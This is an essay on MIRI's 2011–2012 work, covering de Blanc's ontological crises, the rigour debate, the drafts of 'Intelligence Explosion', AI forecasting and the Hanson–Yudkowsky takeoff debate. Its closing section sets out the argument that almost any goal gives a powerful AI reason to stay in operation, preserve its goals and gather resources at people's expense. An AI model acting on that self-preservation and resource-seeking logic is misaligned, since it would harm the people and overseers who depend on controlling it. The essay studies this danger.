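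De Blanc measured each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. He then looked for the two maps with the smallest total mismatch. The maps depend only on how the states lead to one another and what the agent observes in them, not on the states' names.

He tried this on a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four squares and wants to stand on the one at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers there are five squares. He ran a simple search program ten times from random starting maps. In the best result, the two ends of the new corridor matched the two ends of the old one, and the new second and fourth squares matched the old second and third. The new middle square was split almost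 evenly between those two, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right end therefore got a utility of 1 and every other square got 0, as one would hope.

This was an easy test, because the agent can see when it is at the right-hand end. If its goal had been to stand on the old second square, the same map would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. That may be a sensible compromise, but nothing in the method shows that the designer would have wanted it.

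De Blanc also observed that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. By his own figures, this is true for the end squares, but the middle square comes back as itself only 28% of the time. The translated predictions can also be wrong. If the agent steps right from the second of the five squares, it reaches the third, but the old model's prediction, translated by his maps, gives a probability of 0.715 that it lands on the fourth.

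De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation to use on large models. He acknowledged that it does not cover continuous models or an agent whose sensors have been replaced. He also suggested studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, and said he meant his work as a starting point.

MIRI's researchers returned to realistic world models in 2015, and in 2019 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discussed ontological crises in "Embedded Agency", which is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. De Blanc's problem remained unsolved, but MIRI's list has nothing further on it for 2024 or 2025. By then MIRI had turned to governance, and its papers were about evaluations, international agreements and ways to halt dangerous AI work.

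### Was the institute doing serious research?

In November 2011, hours after becoming executive director, Muehlhauser invited questions on LessWrong. A reader called quartz asked what he would do about the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". Quartz said that essentially no academics believed the institute was doing high-quality research, and that most of its publications were high-level arguments. Yudkowsky had said in a talk that building Friendly AI mostly requires a rigorous understanding of AI in general. Quartz reasoned that if this was true, AI researchers should have been able to recognise good work by the institute, and they weren't doing so.

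Shulman replied in the thread that the philosopher David Chalmers considered the institute's work on decision theory a major advance but was frustrated that it had not done more to tell academics about it. He added that Bostrom and a few others had found the institute's work helpful in their own research. This praise came secondhand from an employee, but it suggests that "essentially no academics" was too strong. Shulman conceded that these people were a minority and that the institute had no PhDs on its staff. He thought the main problems were recruitment and secrecy, since Yudkowsky was reluctant to release work that might help others build a general AI.

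Muehlhauser gave his own answer in a video posted on 10 December. He first took the question to be about academic journals. He said that more people read good blog posts and preprints than journal articles, and that journals are averse to ideas that sound weird. He added that publication takes four months to two years, and that authors spend much of their effort adjusting sentences after the important ideas are on paper. His model was the Polymath Project, in which 27 people solved a hard mathematical problem in 37 days in the comments on a blog. He said that LessWrong had done something similar with decision theory, though more slowly.

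These are good reasons to avoid journals, but they don't answer a complaint about rigour. The Polymath participants began with an exact mathematical question, and any competent mathematician could check their answer. Many of the institute's questions did not yet have an exact form.

Quartz had also said that success would mean producing, within 15 years, a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI comparable to the standard works on causality and computation. Muehlhauser liked the idea, as long as the book did not explain how to build dangerous systems. He estimated that the conceptual work for 30 to 40 papers was done and that someone just had to write them. Outsiders had no way to check this claim. The 15 years end in December 2026, and MIRI's list of books includes no such textbook.

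Muehlhauser's list of open problems, *So You Want to Save the World*, appeared on LessWrong around the turn of 2012. The first of its three groups of questions is about designs for safe AI, such as how an agent can reliably reason about changing its own way of making decisions. The second is about goals, including how to work out what people would want on reflection and whether to count only humans. The third is about strategy, from predicting technology to preventing an arms race. Muehlhauser listed Dewey's and de Blanc's problems next to each other in the first group. He called Dewey's paper "only the first step" and wrote that de Blanc's possible solutions needed more development.

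He also warned that he had probably stated all of the problems poorly. One reader soon found that his link for the "5-and-10 problem" led to a description of a different problem. In the actual 5-and-10 problem, an agent that always takes the larger sum has to choose between $5 and $10. It reasons that if it chose $5, $5 would have to be the larger sum, so it should choose $5. The plan was to write more precise versions of the problems before sending them to leading academics.

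That took longer than the institute's reports suggested. In July 2012 MIRI (2012) told its newsletter subscribers that it had outlined its open research problems, as its strategic plan required. But Muehlhauser admitted in *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* that his list gave only broad categories and did not explain the technical research agenda, much of which he thought should stay secret. In October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky still needed to describe "a bunch of open problems" and was considering posting the first draft on Facebook.

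Muehlhauser mentioned neither of the year's formal papers in his answer about rigour, though they were better evidence than anything he cited. Each turned a vague worry into a problem that other people could work on. Hibbard took up Dewey's argument within months, and Armstrong cited it in 2015 when he studied how value learning could go wrong. *Value learning*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, credits Dewey with suggesting the approach in 2011. *Superintelligence 21*, by the organiser of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, calls Dewey's paper the main thing written on value learning in AI safety.

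That compliment also shows how little other work there was. The same post names inverse reinforcement learning, an established branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour, as closely related work. Dewey defined an agent without showing how to build one, de Blanc tested his method on one corridor, and neither proved a theorem. Dewey's paper passed peer review at a conference that accepted 54 of 103 submissions. De Blanc's is not in the institute's own count of peer-reviewed work, which includes only five publications for 2000 to 2011, even with those by associates.

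Quartz therefore exaggerated in suggesting that the institute had nothing an AI researcher could take seriously, though the institute did have very little. Its defence is also weaker because someone it did not employ wrote the more influential of the two papers.

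## The drafts of "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"

Dewey and de Blanc asked how to give a powerful machine good goals. Before either paper came out, Salamon was writing about a separate question, how soon anyone would need the answer. *The Intelligence Explosion*, a January 2011 abstract by Salamon and Bostrom for a planned book of essays, began with past changes in the pace of growth. A few hundred thousand years ago, humanity took about a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. After farming began, this took two centuries, and the modern world economy grows by that much every ninety minutes. Salamon and Bostrom thought that nobody should take today's pace for granted, though they did not think this history proved that AI would bring another speed-up.

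By November Bostrom was no longer a co-author, and Muehlhauser had become one. Muehlhauser (2011), in *Toward an overview analysis of intelligence explosion*, explained why the article still wasn't finished. The Singularity Summit had taken up all of both co-authors' time, and then he had become busy with his new job as executive director. The subject, which ranged from neuroscience and computer hardware to arms races and the economics of machine intelligence, was also too broad for two people. They were trying to compress whole fields into a paragraph or even a sentence, each with a few perfect citations, and one paragraph could take several days. He decided to post the text in pieces and ask LessWrong readers for corrections and references, as in the Polymath Project.

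The most popular reply was about whether "explosion" can be a mass noun. Another reader complained that the institute's concepts were too vague for any new evidence to count against them, and that the institute could therefore hold the same position in a thousand years. Someone suggested simulating an intelligence explosion on a computer. The answer was that a simulation would either need so many simplifying assumptions that it would prove nothing, or be as hard to build as the real thing.

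The introduction came first, as Muehlhauser's *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft* (2011). In it, he and Salamon admitted that people are bad at predicting the future but gave three examples of successful predictions. Leo Szilard foresaw the destructive power of a nuclear chain reaction, Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and Norman Rasmussen's 1975 study of reactor safety anticipated details of the Three Mile Island accident. One reader objected that among a thousand science fiction books there will be one that got something right, and another that Arrhenius was lucky because his errors cancelled out. The introduction to the second draft, which Muehlhauser posted in December, omits all three examples.

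That draft also drops the term "digital intelligence", which the authors had coined to cover both brain emulations and newly designed AI, and uses "AI" for both. It has a longer list of things they would not assume, such as steady growth in computing power or machine consciousness. Both drafts compare an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes, which can happen by many routes. The comparison works better for the arrival of human-level AI than for what comes next. Brain emulation and ordinary programming are different routes to AI, but whichever route is taken, an intelligence explosion then depends on whether smarter machines can keep making smarter machines quickly.

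The finished draft went to peer review and back to LessWrong, probably in early 2012. The paper was still unfinished in December, and a preprint had replaced the draft by 31 March 2012. The chapter then appeared in Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses*, which has a copyright date of 2012.

### Estimating when AI will arrive

The November piece on forecasting tells readers not to trust their gut feelings. Nearly everyone except weather forecasters is overconfident, and experts often do little better than chance. But people still have to decide whether to save for retirement or pay for safety research, so Muehlhauser and Salamon reviewed several other ways of estimating a date.

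One way to forecast AI was to extrapolate from hardware. In 1993, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge used this method and expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, but he later noted that the hardware might be ready before the software. Copying a brain would avoid the software problem. Kurzweil extrapolated progress in computing, brain scanning and neuroscience, and predicted a low-resolution emulation in 2029. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought his approach promising, though many neuroscientists thought the date was too early.

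"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" also suggests measuring progress by research effort instead of by years. If a man digs 100 metres of a ten-kilometre ditch in a day, he should finish in 100 days. In the November text, 20 more diggers join him and they all get steroids. Even without the steroids, 21 diggers would finish in under five days. One reader preferred amphetamines, and a later version used them. Another reader then said that such drugs are not very impressive and proposed backhoes, since people can use early AI software to help develop better AI. The published chapter uses backhoes, which are a better comparison because they do the digging themselves instead of only helping the digger. The change does not address the objection of a third reader, who thought that each new discovery was taking more research than the last. If so, more researchers and better tools may only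 keep progress from slowing.

The most mathematical method starts from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began as a field. Suppose that a toss of the same weighted coin decides each year whether AI arrives. The probability of 56 years without AI is 0.9⁵⁶, or 0.3%, if the yearly chance is 10%, and 0.99⁵⁶, or about 57%, if the yearly chance is 1%. Someone who considered these two rates equally likely in 1956 should have thought the 1% rate about 200 times as likely as the 10% rate by 2012.

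But the model gives little indication of how small the chance is. At 0.1% a year, the probability of 56 years without AI is about 95%, less than twice the probability at 1% a year. Over the next hundred years, though, AI is 63% likely to arrive if the yearly chance is 1%, and less than 10% likely if it is 0.1%. The forecast for the century therefore depends mostly on what one believed before counting the years. The model also keeps the chance the same every year, however many people are working on the problem and whatever they have learned.

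The coin was almost certainly in the 2011 text, because a reader objected to the phrase "statistically independent weighted trials" in the November piece's footnote at this point, and that phrase describes tossing a weighted coin. The figure of 56 years must have been added later, since it runs to 2012. The reader preferred to use a search as the model. Suppose a letter is 80% likely to be in a desk, with an equal chance of being in each of its eight drawers. After seven empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk has fallen to 33%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%. Decades of failure in AI could similarly make success soon more likely and eventual success less likely.

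None of these methods gives a date, and Muehlhauser and Salamon did not choose one. In November they wrote that it would be misguided to be 90% confident that AI would succeed in the coming decade, or 90% confident that it would not arrive this century. They changed "decade" to "century" in the Springer chapter, so they were now saying only that the probability of AI by 2100 was between 10% and 90%. They called this a "significant probability" and admitted that the claim was not scientific.

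One reader of the finished draft asked for a probability distribution. Another, who had never read an article about AI before, could not see how the conclusion followed from the methods. It mostly doesn't follow, because the methods make extreme confidence look unwise but don't produce the 10% or the 90%. In the November thread, a reader had asked what became of a study at Bostrom's institute that was to compare old technological forecasts with what really happened. Bostrom said that it never reached draft form, and that the main thing he learned was that forecasts from the 1960s were too loosely worded for anyone to tell whether they had come true, which is also a problem with "significant probability".

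The November warning about the coming decade was right, since no human-level AI had arrived by late 2021. The other warning looks better every year, because 90% confidence that AI will not arrive this century has become very hard to defend. Muehlhauser and Salamon had hoped for a measure of AI progress that was smooth enough to extrapolate and would also show when human-level AI was close. Chess ratings were smooth, but a chess program could only play chess. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, now has a better candidate: the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported in March 2025 that this length had been doubling about every seven months and had reached about an hour. These tasks are largely about software, so nobody can tell what task length would correspond to matching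 people in virtually every field, which was the chapter's definition of AI.

### Why one digital mind could matter so much

The world already had seven billion human-level minds in 2011. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that adding a digital one would still make a big difference because it could move from one computer to another.

Human nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less and can't be swapped for faster ones, but an AI is software and would run faster on a faster computer. One reader objected that signal speed is not what people usually mean by the speed of a computer. The comparison is poor, but the argument needs only faster hardware. How sudden the change would be depends on whether software or computing power is ready last. Salamon and Bostrom wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck, in which case there might already be enough hardware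 to run the first AI far faster than a person thinks. If computing power is the bottleneck, the first AI may be slow and expensive, and other people will have time to prepare.

Copying matters more. Designing the first digital mind takes years of research, but making the second takes only a computer to run it on. Owners would keep adding copies until another copy earned less than its computing cost. Copies also share what they learn. In the drafts' example, a million identical digital workers send one worker on a summer training course and then copy its new skills to the rest, so the return is about a million times larger than when one person takes the course. If the course makes a worker 5% more productive, the million gain the output of 50,000 extra workers for one tuition fee. AI companies already do something similar when they train a model once and run it in many copies.

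The November text discussed shared goals, which the January abstract did not mention. Someone who suddenly earns 500 times a subsistence income cannot work 500 times as many hours. He could hire 500 people, but he would have to manage them, and they would have their own interests. Copies that all care about the same outcome would avoid most of these problems, as long as the work can be divided into parts and done in parallel.

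A reader of the finished draft thought this overlooked a drawback. Suppose many copies research a subject, and each takes one page of search results and follows up whatever looks interesting. Because they have the same interests, they will often read the same things and neglect the same things. A billion Einsteins, for example, might all ignore quantum physics. The duplicated reading seems manageable, because the copies can divide up the work in advance. The shared gaps are harder to fix, since no copy would know what they were all missing. The draft's point about editing offers a partial solution, which is to make the copies different.

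Editing is possible because a digital mind has settings that people can change precisely and change back. Magnetic stimulation of part of the brain can temporarily improve a person's working memory, apparently by making groups of neurons more or less excitable. In a brain emulation, that excitability would be a number someone could adjust. One reader suggested that a digital mind could also save its exact state, run slightly different versions of itself on the same problem, and see which did best. Psychologists can't do this with people, who remember the first test when they take the second. But the more the copies differ, the less certain it is that a skill learned by one will work in another, so variety would reduce the group's benefit from sharing skills.

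### Self-improvement and the debate with Hanson

The remaining step is Good's loop, in which machines design ever better machines. Muehlhauser and Salamon pointed out that "self-improvement" is a misleading name for this, because a machine could build a separate successor instead of rewriting its own code, or several machines could design a successor together.

The January and November drafts said that the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff was small. The Springer chapter withdraws that claim and mentions, without going into it, a significant debate over how fast and how local the takeoff would be. A footnote gives a reason for caution from the economist Robin Hanson, that tasks machines can't yet do will hold up the rest. Suppose machines do their share of the work instantly, while people do the remainder at the old speed. Automating half the work doubles the speed of research,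 and automating 51% makes it about 2.04 times as fast. But going from 98% to 99% raises the speed-up from 50 to 100 times, and at 100% there is no human bottleneck left. Progress could therefore look modest for a long time and then become very fast.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguished three feedback loops where the 2011 drafts mostly had one. AI can write better AI software, design better computer chips, or help build more chips. The software loop is the fastest because new software can run on existing machines, while a new chip design has to be manufactured and a new factory takes years to build. But if better software requires ever larger experiments, the supply of chips will limit the software loop too.

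Hanson's more basic disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether a single project could get far ahead of everyone else. They debated this in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) includes a transcript. Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a few deep insights working in a basement and building an AI that could reprogram itself. Hanson thought this was unlikely but possible, and he was glad that somebody was working on it.

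Hanson's main reason was that minds are powerful because of all the things they contain, not because of a clever overall design. He compared minds to cities. A planner could lay out a better New York in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's value comes from the number of people in it and the many particular things they do. Innovation also tends to come from many small improvements. Earlier in the debate, in 2008, Hanson had given the example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and never pulled ahead of other groups.

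Yudkowsky replied by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains have almost the same areas as human brains, and the two lineages separated only about five million years ago, yet chimpanzees don't do science, so a small change in design seems to have made an enormous difference. He guessed that AI needed about ten more major insights rather than a thousand. Hanson doubted that brain design was the explanation and gave more weight to the social instincts that let people work together.

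Language models have so far fitted Hanson's account better on one point. He said a machine starting from nothing would be hopelessly far behind and would somehow need people's knowledge transferred to it. Training on huge amounts of human writing transferred much of that knowledge. But it also gave many abilities to systems with a fairly simple general design, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. It also leaves open what happens once machines do most of the research.

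### The danger and the advice

Muehlhauser and Salamon also had to explain why powerful machines would be dangerous. They argued that almost any goal gives a machine reason to stay in operation, keep its goal, become more capable and gather resources. Salamon and Bostrom had compared this to people paving over forests because they have other uses for the land, not because they hate trees. A machine whose goals leave out what people value could treat people the same way. One reader proposed arranging the world so that harming people would not be in the machine's interest. That works between parties who need each other, but Muehlhauser and Salamon thought people would have nothing to offer a machine that was better than them at everything.

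The book's editors printed a reply from Hanson after the chapter, reproduced in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. He thought AI was mostly beside the point. He argued that human power has grown throughout history, that the growth has sped up, and that values have changed faster whenever power grew faster. People therefore see more change in a lifetime than their ancestors did, and the old have more to dislike in the young who are replacing them. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. In his view, Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted complete success, and wanted the world to slow down until they could have it. Hanson called this "value totalitarianism", comparing it to rulers who give up economic growth to keep political control. He doubted it was feasible and feared the concentration of power needed to attempt it, though he conceded that it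 deserved consideration.

A LessWrong commenter later defended the chapter by saying that its worry was about vaguely brain-like AI, not copies of real human brains. But the Springer chapter names whole brain emulations among the designs that may have no clear place to insert good goals, so Hanson had read it correctly. His comparison is weaker for machines not copied from a person. Children start out with human brains and grow up among humans, so their values differ from their parents' within fairly narrow limits, and they seldom want to exterminate their parents. Whether a newly designed AI would stay within such limits is a question of fact, and calling it a descendant does not answer it. The worry about power is harder to dismiss, because someone would have to choose the machine's values and stop everyone else from building a machine with different ones.

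The chapter's advice is milder than Hanson's phrase suggests. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted progress on AI safety to outpace progress on AI capability, so that the first superhuman machines would be safe. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed a "Nanny AI" that would hold off more powerful machines while people worked out what they wanted, but Muehlhauser and Salamon suspected that building it safely would require solving nearly all the same problems, including the one de Blanc had worked on.

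A reader of the finished draft objected that a group which held back its own capability research would let others take the lead, and that a worldwide agreement might come too late. He also hoped that the market would help, because people won't buy unsafe machines. The first objection doesn't apply to the other way of following the advice, which is to do more safety research, but that may not be enough if capability research is speeding up as well. The reader himself supplied the best argument against relying on the market, which is that societies knowingly trade lives for speed when they set speed limits.
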